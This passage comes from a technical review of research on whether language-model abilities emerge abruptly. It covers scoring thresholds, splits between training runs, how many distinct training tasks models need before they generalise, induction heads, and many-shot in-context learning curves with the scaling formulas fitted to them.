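Wei says he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone predicting all-or-nothing or multiple-choice scores from smooth ones. He and his colleagues had noticed that the loss on right answers improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would start to rise. The Windows on Theory post gives one reason such predictions may be hard. Predicting performance on a complex task from performance on its parts requires knowing the parts, and for many tasks nobody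 knows how to break them down before a model has solved them.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) find that the probability a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question isn't enough to predict its score, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong options. If the right option has 30%, the model chooses it when the three wrong options have about 23% each, but not when one of them has 40%. Forecasters must therefore also predict how the probability of each wrong option changes as models grow. So the smooth quantity that explains a jump in multiple-choice scores after the fact may be of little use for predicting it, even if that quantity follows its scaling law perfectly.

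In its slides, the ReFORM Reading Group (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether many abilities that people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities at all. Unlike an addition problem, which has one correct string of digits, a mathematical proof can be written correctly in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one wording is little evidence of whether a model can write a correct proof.

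### Runs that differ only by chance

Training runs of the same size can split into successes and failures, and this split might also be an effect of scoring with a threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using models they had trained on addition. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which measures how close the model came to getting everything right and changes gradually if the token losses do. The runs still fell into two clusters on this measure.

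They found the same thing in language models with half a billion parameters. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they gave the last layers of a Qwen2.5 model new random weights 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most versions scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero while the rest reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better. The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on the right answers, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The general training loss, by contrast, had a smooth distribution with one peak. When they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the 10% mixture, no version stayed near zero.

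In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples consistent with both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer models averaged about 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the simpler rule.

These results count against both views. A continuous score did not make the clusters disappear, so the difference between successful and failed runs is real. But a single series of models may appear to jump at a size well above the smallest that can learn the task. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

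Zhao and colleagues also offer an explanation for one of Wei's strongest examples, tasks where performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Wei doubts that any change of metric would smooth out this pattern. When Zhao and colleagues made their counting models wider, average accuracy also dipped and then recovered. Accuracy rose steadily among the runs that scored above 50%, but the share of such runs dipped.

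The experiments are small, and replacing the last layers of a finished model is only a rough substitute for training it again from scratch. In the MMLU case, the failed versions didn't give valid answers, so they failed mostly at learning the format. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether its abilities split in this way, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

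### Sudden changes during training

Recent work has moved from comparing finished models of different sizes to following one model as it trains, which avoids the gaps between sizes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses continuous measures, as Schaeffer and colleagues had called for. It tracks several properties of a small model's output, including word length, vocabulary and how widely the statistics scatter, and finds that they change abruptly at the same point in training. None of these is an all-or-nothing score, so it is hard to attribute the simultaneous change to a scoring threshold.

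*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is correct. A model gets a point if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, which is a threshold score. The continuous version is the difference between the two log-probabilities. For most grammatical rules, this difference grew during the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose, while the general training loss fell smoothly throughout. Different rules improved at different times, so the general loss could not be used to predict when each would be learned. The result shows that the threshold did not produce the gains in accuracy, though the growth in the difference was not necessarily sudden.

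*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inside of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It cites sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from single training runs, in which the weights keep changing, so it is stronger evidence that learning can be abrupt than that a fixed model changes abruptly when it reads a longer prompt.

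### What each side has established

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a steep curve under all-or-nothing scoring is not evidence of a sudden change in the models. Gradual improvement better explains GPT-3's arithmetic results. Critics have shown that it can't explain every case, since some thresholds and some splits between runs persist under continuous scores. But they have not shown that anyone could have predicted when any of these would appear, or that they are common in large models.

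*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing new cases by scoring the same models with both the original metric and a continuous one, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If the continuous score also departs from its trend, the jump is genuine. Neither side seems to dispute this test. It would also work for an optimiser with a growing list of past instructions, provided the experimenter records both how probable the right answers become and how many problems the new instructions solve.

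## How many training tasks and instructions a model needs before it generalises

Jumps in ability can also appear when only the variety of the training data grows, while its amount and the model's size stay fixed. In several experiments, small models failed to generalise, meaning to carry out tasks that were not in the training data, until they had trained on some minimum number of distinct tasks. These results don't show that there is a similar minimum for the number of examples or past instructions in a prompt.

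### A threshold at about 400 rules

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models to rewrite strings of letters. Each instruction was a rule such as iss → art, which replaces the first "iss" in a string with "art", so "mississippi" becomes "martissippi". In the main experiment, the strings had 50 letters and the patterns had 20.

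The models had the GPT-2 design with six layers and started from random weights. Each trained on a million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples per rule. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

| Distinct training rules | Examples per rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Never generalises |
| About 400 | About 2,500 | Accuracy rises sharply |
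| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | Always generalises |

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules did not generalise, even with thousands of examples of each rule, but a handful of examples per rule was enough when there were very many rules. The paper gives the cut-off as 400 in one place and 500 in another, so the exact number is uncertain.

*From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *ONLY-IF*, two other 2024 papers by the same three researchers, present this experiment again rather than replicate it. Finding the same threshold in all three papers is therefore no reason to trust it more.

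The first paper doesn't define its accuracy score. If a string counted as correct only when all 50 letters were right, the sharp rise could come partly from the scoring. If errors were independent, an increase in per-letter accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the score from 8% to 61%. The paper doesn't report a continuous score that would settle this.

A variant of the experiment suggests that the models' behaviour does change, though not necessarily all at once. Zhang and colleagues added cases in which the pattern didn't occur in the string, so the right answer was the unchanged string. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, including those that needed rewriting. They had learned to copy the input rather than to make replacements with a few mistakes. Models trained on more than about 400 rules made the replacements too.

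The threshold also moves with the data. In a harder test, the pattern occurred between one and 20 times, and the model still had to replace only the first occurrence. Accuracy depended on the number of rules and on how often the pattern occurred in the training strings:

| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
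| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

A thousand rules are enough for the basic task but not for every version of it. When a few rules took up most of the million examples, accuracy dropped steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules but hardly at all for those trained on 10,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarest rules, which contribute so little that 1,000 rules have the effect of fewer than 500.

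Training on many rules is also not enough if the rules are all alike. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on highly regular patterns, such as letters repeated several times (aaabbbccc). These models scored zero on less regular patterns. Adding a second kind of pattern, with repeated blocks (abcabc), didn't help. Adding a third kind, with mirrored blocks, did help, but models trained on 500 rules or fewer still failed.

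### Memorising the tasks or learning the method

A threshold like this would make sense if a model could do well in training by two methods, only one of which works on new tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where both methods have exact formulas.

Each task in the study is a list w of eight coefficients. Each input x is a list of eight random numbers, and the output y is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The model reads up to 16 solved examples of one task and predicts y at each new x. The coefficients come from a fixed set of M lists during training and are new in the test.

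One method is to memorise the M lists and work out from the examples which is in use. It estimates w as an average of the stored lists, each weighted by how well it fits:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−(squared errors of list i on the examples) / 2σ²)

This is the best possible method for the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that calculates the coefficients from the examples alone:

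ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best method when the coefficients come from a normal distribution, which lets them take any value.

For example, suppose a task has a single coefficient whose true value is 5, the stored values are 1 and 3, and every example has input 1 and output 5. The memorising method estimates 3, however many examples it gets. Ridge regression estimates 5n/(n + 0.25) after n examples, which is 4.0 after one, 4.7 after four and 4.9 after sixteen.

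With up to 64 training tasks, the transformers in the experiment performed like the memorising method. As the number of tasks grew, their performance on new tasks moved gradually, without a jump, towards that of ridge regression.

The threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training changes. Up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more training on the same tasks moved the model towards memorising them, as expected, because memorising gives a lower training loss. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, more training moved the model's predictions closer to ridge regression instead. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited training data per task, the gradual curve would become a sharp switch. This is an extrapolation, although training a smaller model for four times as long did not move its threshold.

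The threshold for that smaller model was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a model with more capacity can memorise more before it has to learn a general method. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in emergence, where larger models gain an ability first. The threshold also rose with task complexity, roughly doubling each time the number of coefficients doubled.

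### Induction heads

To learn anything from a prompt, a model needs a mechanism for using earlier text. The best-studied one is the induction head. Transformers, the usual design for language models, contain attention heads, which let the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that works with another one in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains the name "Anna Petrov" and later reaches "Anna" again, where each name is one token.

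1. At every token, the head in the earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The position of "Petrov" now carries the information that "Anna" preceded it.
2. When the text reaches the second "Anna", the induction head searches for earlier positions that carry the information "Anna came before". It finds "Petrov".
3. It copies what it found, which raises the probability of "Petrov" as the next token.

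The same procedure works on random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the name in training. Some researchers also use copying circuits of this kind to explain how models learn the structure of a graph from a prompt.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers throughout training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. Loss is a continuous measure, so the sudden rise can't be a result of all-or-nothing scoring.

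Experiments also provide evidence that the heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally form no induction heads, which need two layers, and they gain little in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could read the preceding token directly, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced their in-context learning.

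The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots from these models' training and did no removal experiments on the full-scale models. They also point out that something else developing at the same time, such as a general ability to combine information across layers, might produce both the heads and the improvement.

Later work has partly explained why the change is abrupt. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held selected internal signals fixed during training and identified three interacting subcircuits that produce the change. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, derive the abruptness in a simplified transformer from two main quantities, which are how strongly one head attends to the preceding token and how strongly the next head attends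 to a match. Neither reduces the loss much without the other. Weak statistical regularities in the training sequences slowly increase both while the loss hardly changes. Once both are large enough, the loss falls steeply.

The number of training tokens at which this happens varies. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that it happens at around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models they trained and 2 billion in the Pythia models. They found that it also depends on the number of weight updates, so changing how much text goes into each update changes the token count.

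Longer training sequences also delay it, by an amount that depends on the setup. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training time needed grows with the square of the context length. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, the training time grows more slowly than the context length. Both results are about sequence length during training and don't imply that a trained model's behaviour changes at some prompt length.

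### A race and a shortage of space

Gibson and colleagues also find two separate thresholds in the number of training tasks. Each task is a Markov chain with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one of K training chains and predicts the next state. It can either memorise the K tables of probabilities and identify which one applies, or use an induction head to count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The second method works for any chain.

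The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, comes from a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form. Later training does more to improve whichever mechanism is ahead early, so a small lead can decide the outcome. Of 64 training runs with 94 chains, some formed the induction head quickly and the rest did not form it within 50,000 steps. Two interventions support this account. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold, and helping the model memorise by telling it which chain it was reading raised the threshold about tenfold.

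The upper threshold, roughly 7,000 chains, seems to come from the model's limited capacity. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, a model learns the general method first but eventually switches to memorising if training continues. Above 7,000, it can't store the chains well enough for memorising to be worthwhile, so the general method should last. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how much longer models took to switch as the number of chains grew. A second way of estimating the threshold gave about 5,000.

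With 1,000 chains, then, whether a model generalises depends on when training stops. Regression models trained on too few tasks behaved similarly, coming close to ridge regression early in training and then diverging from it. A capacity limit would also explain why enlarging the small regression model raised its threshold.

### Instruction tuning in large pre-trained models

For practical instruction tuning, the evidence points to steady gains as the number of training tasks grows. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks of 76 types, each with a written definition and examples. They tuned versions of T5, a pre-trained Google model, on up to 757 of the tasks and tested the tuned models on 119 English tasks held out of training.

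Scores rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and about 54 with all 757, or roughly 2.3 points per doubling. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help. These results agree with Zhang and colleagues that variety matters more than repetition, but they do not show the same sharp threshold.

Performance on individual tasks could still jump even though the published curve is smooth. The curve averages over all the test tasks, and its score, ROUGE-L, gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer.

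Chung and colleagues (2022) expanded FLAN, a Google collection of instruction-tuning tasks, to 1,836 tasks. Most of the gain in performance came from the first few hundred tasks. Adding more helped less, and there was no sudden jump.

Pre-trained models can still fail when the variety of training instructions is very low. Such models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the harder task of replacing a word and encrypting the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. When they tuned it on few instructions, it handled only the cases where nothing needed replacing, but tuning it on more instructions fixed this. They also tuned another pre-trained model, Mistral 7B, to apply rules of algebra. Training on more distinct rules improved its results on new rules, even though the number of examples stayed at 50,000.

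### Why toy thresholds may not carry over

A small model trained from random weights has to learn from the rewriting examples to treat the first part of the input as a rule, find a pattern, and copy the rest. A large pre-trained model has usually learned most of this already. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, induction heads formed in the first 1–2% of training. If the threshold at 400 rules marks the point where a model learns to search and replace, a model that starts with that skill would not show the threshold.

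The thresholds also depend on being able to count tasks. This is straightforward when every rewriting rule applies the same operation to different letters, or when regression tasks differ only in their coefficients. But Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of ordinary text into tasks or measure their diversity. A collection of 757 language tasks, for example, may contain many near-duplicates and a few that teach something new.

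Even among the toy experiments, the figures range from about 94 chains to over 16,000 regression tasks, and they change with model size, training time and task complexity. None of them can serve as an estimate for a large model. They shouldn't be dismissed altogether, though, because the Llama 2 result suggests that a model may need enough variety to learn an operation that is new to it.

### From the training data to the prompt

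The 1,600 past instructions in an optimiser's prompt can't be meaningfully compared with the 1,000 rules that were enough for models to generalise when rewriting strings. Training on those rules changed the models' weights over 50 passes through a million solved examples, while the optimiser's weights stay fixed as it processes the past instructions.

The single-coefficient example shows how adding training tasks differs from adding examples to the prompt. The number of training tasks determines whether the model memorises or uses ridge regression. With the method set, adding examples to the prompt moves the ridge estimate steadily from 4.0 towards 5, while the memorising estimate stays at 3. Neither estimate jumps at a particular number of examples, even if the model switched suddenly between the two methods during training.

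Induction heads follow the same pattern in language models, forming abruptly during training. Before they form, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text. Afterwards, it keeps falling gradually as the text gets longer, with no jump at any particular length, so the model benefits from more of the context.

Training may affect whether the optimiser can use the added history at all. A model that did not learn during training how to learn from scored attempts might gain nothing from 1,600 of them, while a model with different training might improve steadily on the same list. To find such a training threshold, an experimenter would have to compare differently trained models on the same history, because lengthening the history for one model would not reveal it.

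## What happens when a prompt holds hundreds or thousands of examples

Once training has fixed a model's weights, an experimenter can still vary the number of solved examples in the prompt. As that number grows, performance may rise steadily, level off, rise and then fall, or stay flat and rise late. One model can show several of these shapes on different tasks. *AdapShot* reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, counting an answer only if it exactly matches the reference:

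| Task | 0 examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 16.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 1.2% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 23.2% | out of memory |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 13.6% | 10.7% | 14.6% | 45.6% | out of memory |

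The first two tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The model scored 17% and 20%, probably because it often answered in the wrong format. Much of the early rise may therefore come from learning the expected format rather than the task.

The best number of examples also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B scores between 50% and 60% on CoLA however many examples it gets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its accuracy falls from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512.

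### Long rises on tasks with many labels

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 far more examples than earlier prompts could hold. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who ran similar tests on open models in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, report that the Gemini study found improvements in both classification and tasks that require longer answers.

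Bertsch and colleagues tested models on five tasks of sorting short texts, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents. Their main model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a context window extended to 80,000 tokens. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised its accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, or about 5.5 points per doubling. Accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples.

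Part of this gain may come from the examples covering more of the labels. One of the tasks, Clinic-150, has 151 labels. If all are equally common, 10 random examples include about 6% of them, 100 include about 48%, and 1,000 include nearly all. Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model's output to valid labels, but a model is still unlikely to choose a label that doesn't appear in the examples.

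Covering every label doesn't explain all of the gain, though. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the bank messages with the same number of examples for each label. One example per label (77 in all) was enough to show the model every label, but accuracy kept rising until there were 50 to 70 per label (3,850 to 5,390 in all), then levelled off.

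Performance levels off much sooner on tasks with few labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, tested several models with up to 128 examples. With only two labels to choose from, models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families stopped improving after about 32 examples. With more labels, no model had clearly levelled off at 128.

### Plateaus in stronger models

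O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, changed the rules of arithmetic and had models infer the new rule from examples. For instance, if the rule adds 5 to every result, 123 + 10 equals 138. There were nine kinds of rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Examples | 0 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 accuracy | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |

The score without examples is not evidence that the model knew the new rules, because the ordinary answer is also right for about a fifth of the problems. Improvement slowed at around 32 examples, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as a plateau, but accuracy kept rising. It rose by about 3.3 points per doubling from 8 to 64 examples and by 1.3 per doubling from 64 to 512. Going from 64 to 512 examples removed almost a quarter of the remaining errors.

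Other strong models also level off early on easy tasks. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy soon stopped improving, but the number of invalid labels kept falling. Some of the earlier gain came from learning which labels existed.

A more recent comparison, *EdgeBench* (2026), varied the size of the context window instead of the number of examples. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The result is relevant to optimisers because the extra space held the model's own working history, but two window sizes are too few to show the shape of the curve between window size and score.

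### Declines, and what they have in common

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in versions with million-token context windows. They put up to 1,300 solved mathematics problems in the prompt and ran each test 20 times. Performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples in both models, though less so in the larger one. They conclude that language models are good at learning from a few examples but not from many.

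That conclusion is too broad, since Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop on nearly all their tasks, even with the longest prompts. The number 900 isn't special either. In Upasani and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B did best on a set of hard science questions with only four worked solutions in the prompt, and got worse with more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the arithmetic experiment dropped sharply after 128 examples.

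Long examples may explain part of the difference, because they fill the context window sooner, and length alone can reduce accuracy. In a standard set of competition problems, a worked solution takes roughly 190 to 410 tokens. If the problems used by Hu and colleagues were similar, 900 solutions would take 170,000 to 370,000 tokens, compared with about 27,000 for a thousand bank messages.

The effect of adding examples also depends on the task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) increased the number of examples given to Qwen2.5-72B from 128 to 1,024. Scores improved significantly on Break, which requires splitting questions into steps, and on SMCalFlow, which requires translating requests into a specialized programming notation. Scores fell somewhat on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on HellaSwag, which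 tests common sense.

Extra examples may help most when they convey something unfamiliar to the model, such as a special notation. This may explain the results better than the paper's suggestion that open-ended tasks benefit more. Translation is open-ended too, but Upasani and colleagues found only small gains there, perhaps because a model already knows how to translate between common languages.

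Choosing better examples can also matter more than adding more. With 128 examples, the paper's selection method scored 77.3% on MNLI, compared with 61.6% for random examples.

### A late rise that may not be a new ability

The SVAMP scores come closest to a jump, with accuracy staying below 15% up to 256 examples and then tripling at 512. But the model probably didn't learn to solve word problems from the additional 256. Without any examples, it scored 45.6% on GSM8K, a set of word problems that usually take more steps. On SVAMP, it reached 79.0% with AdapShot's own method, which ranks the examples by relevance to each question and stops adding them when the model appears confident. The strict scoring may have hidden this ability until the model picked up the right format.

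Performance can also get worse before it gets better. On GSM8K, the same model fell from 45.6% with no examples to 30.5% with eight, then recovered to 45.0% with 256 and reached 58.1% with 512. Bertsch and colleagues describe a related pattern, called "early ascent", in which performance peaks with a few examples and improves again only with many more. Lin and Lee (2024) propose that this happens because a few examples can lead a model to a familiar task that is only similar to the right one.

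### What the formulas predict for ten times as many examples

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas for such curves. Three are general-purpose curves in which n is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the table, the first two give a loss, which falls as the model improves, and the third gives the probability of the right answer.

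| Formula | Form | Effect of ten times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | L∞ + C × n^(−α) | Multiplies the loss above the floor L∞ by 10^(−α), whatever the starting number |
| Bounded power law | L∞ + C × (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) | Very little while n is far below n₀; close to the power law when n is far above it |
| Logistic | p₀ + G / (1 + (n₀/n)^α) | Multiplies the gain by almost 10^α while n is far below n₀; very little when n is far above it |

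The fourth formula assumes that the model is deciding which task the examples come from. In its simplest form, there are two candidates, the right task and a wrong one. The model starts with prior probabilities ρ₊ and ρ₋ for them. Examples like those in the prompt have probability P₊ under the right task and P₋ under the wrong one. After n examples, the odds in favour of the right task are:

odds = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

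K measures how much the model learns from each example. The predicted probability of the next right answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by these odds. Every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a strong prior against the right task delays the shift to that task but can't prevent it.

Suppose P₊ is 80%, P₋ is 40%, and the odds start at 1 to 1,000 against the right task. If K is 1, each example doubles the odds. If K is 0.02, doubling the odds takes 50 examples. The table compares both cases with a power law for the loss, with L∞ = 0.2, C = 2 and α = 0.3:

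| Examples | Power law | Bayesian, K = 1 | Bayesian, K = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 80% | 80% |

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in examples helps, but by less than the one before, whereas under the Bayesian formula a tenfold increase can do almost nothing or produce nearly the whole gain. Most of the rise that looks like a jump in the last column is spread between about 340 and 660 examples, and the model treats every example the same way. The formula therefore allows a late rise when each example carries little evidence and the model strongly favours another task at the start.

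Arora and colleagues first tested the formulas on small models they had trained on artificial sequences. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest average error, 0.049 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic formula and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

They then fitted the formulas to results from seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. So there is little reason to prefer one formula for a large model, even though their predictions for ten times as many examples can differ widely.

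None of the four formulas can describe a rise followed by a fall, because each curve moves in only one direction. Forecasting with any of them therefore means assuming that a longer prompt does no harm. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each context window because many models got worse there.

### Recognising, retrieving and learning

When performance rises as examples are added, the examples may be helping the model recognise a task it already knows. One of them may resemble the question closely enough for the model to retrieve the answer, or the model may be learning a new rule from them. The rising curve alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

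If the examples only help with recognition, adding more should soon stop helping. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a related effect. In its experiments, a model reads a random path through a network of points and predicts which point lies two steps from another. Solved examples improved the predictions even when they came from a different network, so they can't have supplied the facts the model needed. They seem to have prompted the model to use what it had already worked out from the path. The gains gradually levelled off as the number of examples rose to 32.

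Retrieval can keep improving for much longer, since every added example is another chance of a close match. Bertsch and colleagues think this explains most of the gains in their experiments. To test it, they divided the list into blocks and let each example draw only on its own block, the two before it and the first block. The question could still draw on every example. On the bank messages, blocks of 50 examples preserved 95% of normal performance.

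The model therefore didn't need to relate examples across the whole list, but it did need some context for each one, since blocks of fewer than 10 examples gave accuracy close to zero. Order also mattered, since grouping 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

The benefit of choosing examples that resemble the question also supports retrieval. On the bank messages, this beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500, presumably because a large random set usually contains good matches. In the comparison by Upasani and colleagues, the best setting used only 77 examples, chosen for their similarity to the question.

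*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) measured how much different tasks depend on retrieval. The researchers scored models after removing the 10% of examples least similar to the question, scored them again after instead removing the 10% most similar, and divided the first score by the second. If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 64% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25. Ratios were high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation.

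Zou and colleagues infer that tasks with a ratio near 1 require the model to learn from all the examples. But a model that ignored the examples would also have a ratio of 1. On these tasks, many of the 12 models they tested struggled even with short prompts, and all of them got worse between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of the longest prompts repeated examples because there were too few to fill the window, so longer prompts did not always contain more information.

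Results in mathematics are better evidence that models do more than retrieve similar examples from the prompt. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions. Choosing examples similar to the question helped with the bank messages but hurt in geometry and number theory, where similar-looking problems can need different methods. Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, improved on geometry from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning got 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such mode, sometimes got worse as examples were added.

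Reversed labels test whether examples can override what a model learned in training. Agarwal and colleagues show the model financial news with the sentiment labels switched, so recognising the familiar task leads to wrong answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeats this test and finds that the model needs many more examples to adopt the switched labels than to adopt a persona. The paper fits this pattern with an S-shaped curve.

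Other results on reversed labels conflict. Small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) followed reversed labels on film reviews only about half the time, no better than guessing. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also finds that examples alone work badly with reversed labels and that fine-tuning does much better. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including two with only about 1.3 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text provided. Small size alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from following them.

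A model could succeed with reversed labels without learning the reversal as a rule, by finding a similar example and copying its label. The altered arithmetic is a stricter test, because copying the answer to a similar sum usually gives a wrong answer. As Qwen2.5-72B saw more examples, it gave fewer answers that were right under ordinary arithmetic and more that were right under the altered rules, but also more that were wrong under both. It was evidently applying a new rule, though not always the right one.

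Stating the rule was often more effective than adding examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and no examples, but only 47.2% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring slightly higher with 512 examples than with the rule alone (87.2% against 83.7%). It reached 96.4% with both.

Retrieval is of limited use to an optimiser, because Yang and colleagues ask for an instruction that differs from all those in the prompt. The optimiser has to infer why some instructions score higher than others, which is closer to inferring an arithmetic rule than to sorting bank messages. The results on arithmetic and geometry are therefore a better guide to what 1,600 past instructions would add than the long, steady rises in classification. In arithmetic and geometry, the gains depended heavily on the model and had slowed by a few hundred examples even in GPT-5.

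## Abrupt changes inside a single context

The best evidence that a longer context can cause a fixed model's behavior to change abruptly comes from experiments simpler than the many-shot tests. In these experiments, the text follows a hidden pattern, and the experimenter tracks the model's predictions as the text grows.

### A walk through a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program started at one word and kept moving to a random neighbour above, below or beside it, writing down each word it reached. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list without describing the grid, and the model predicted the next word.

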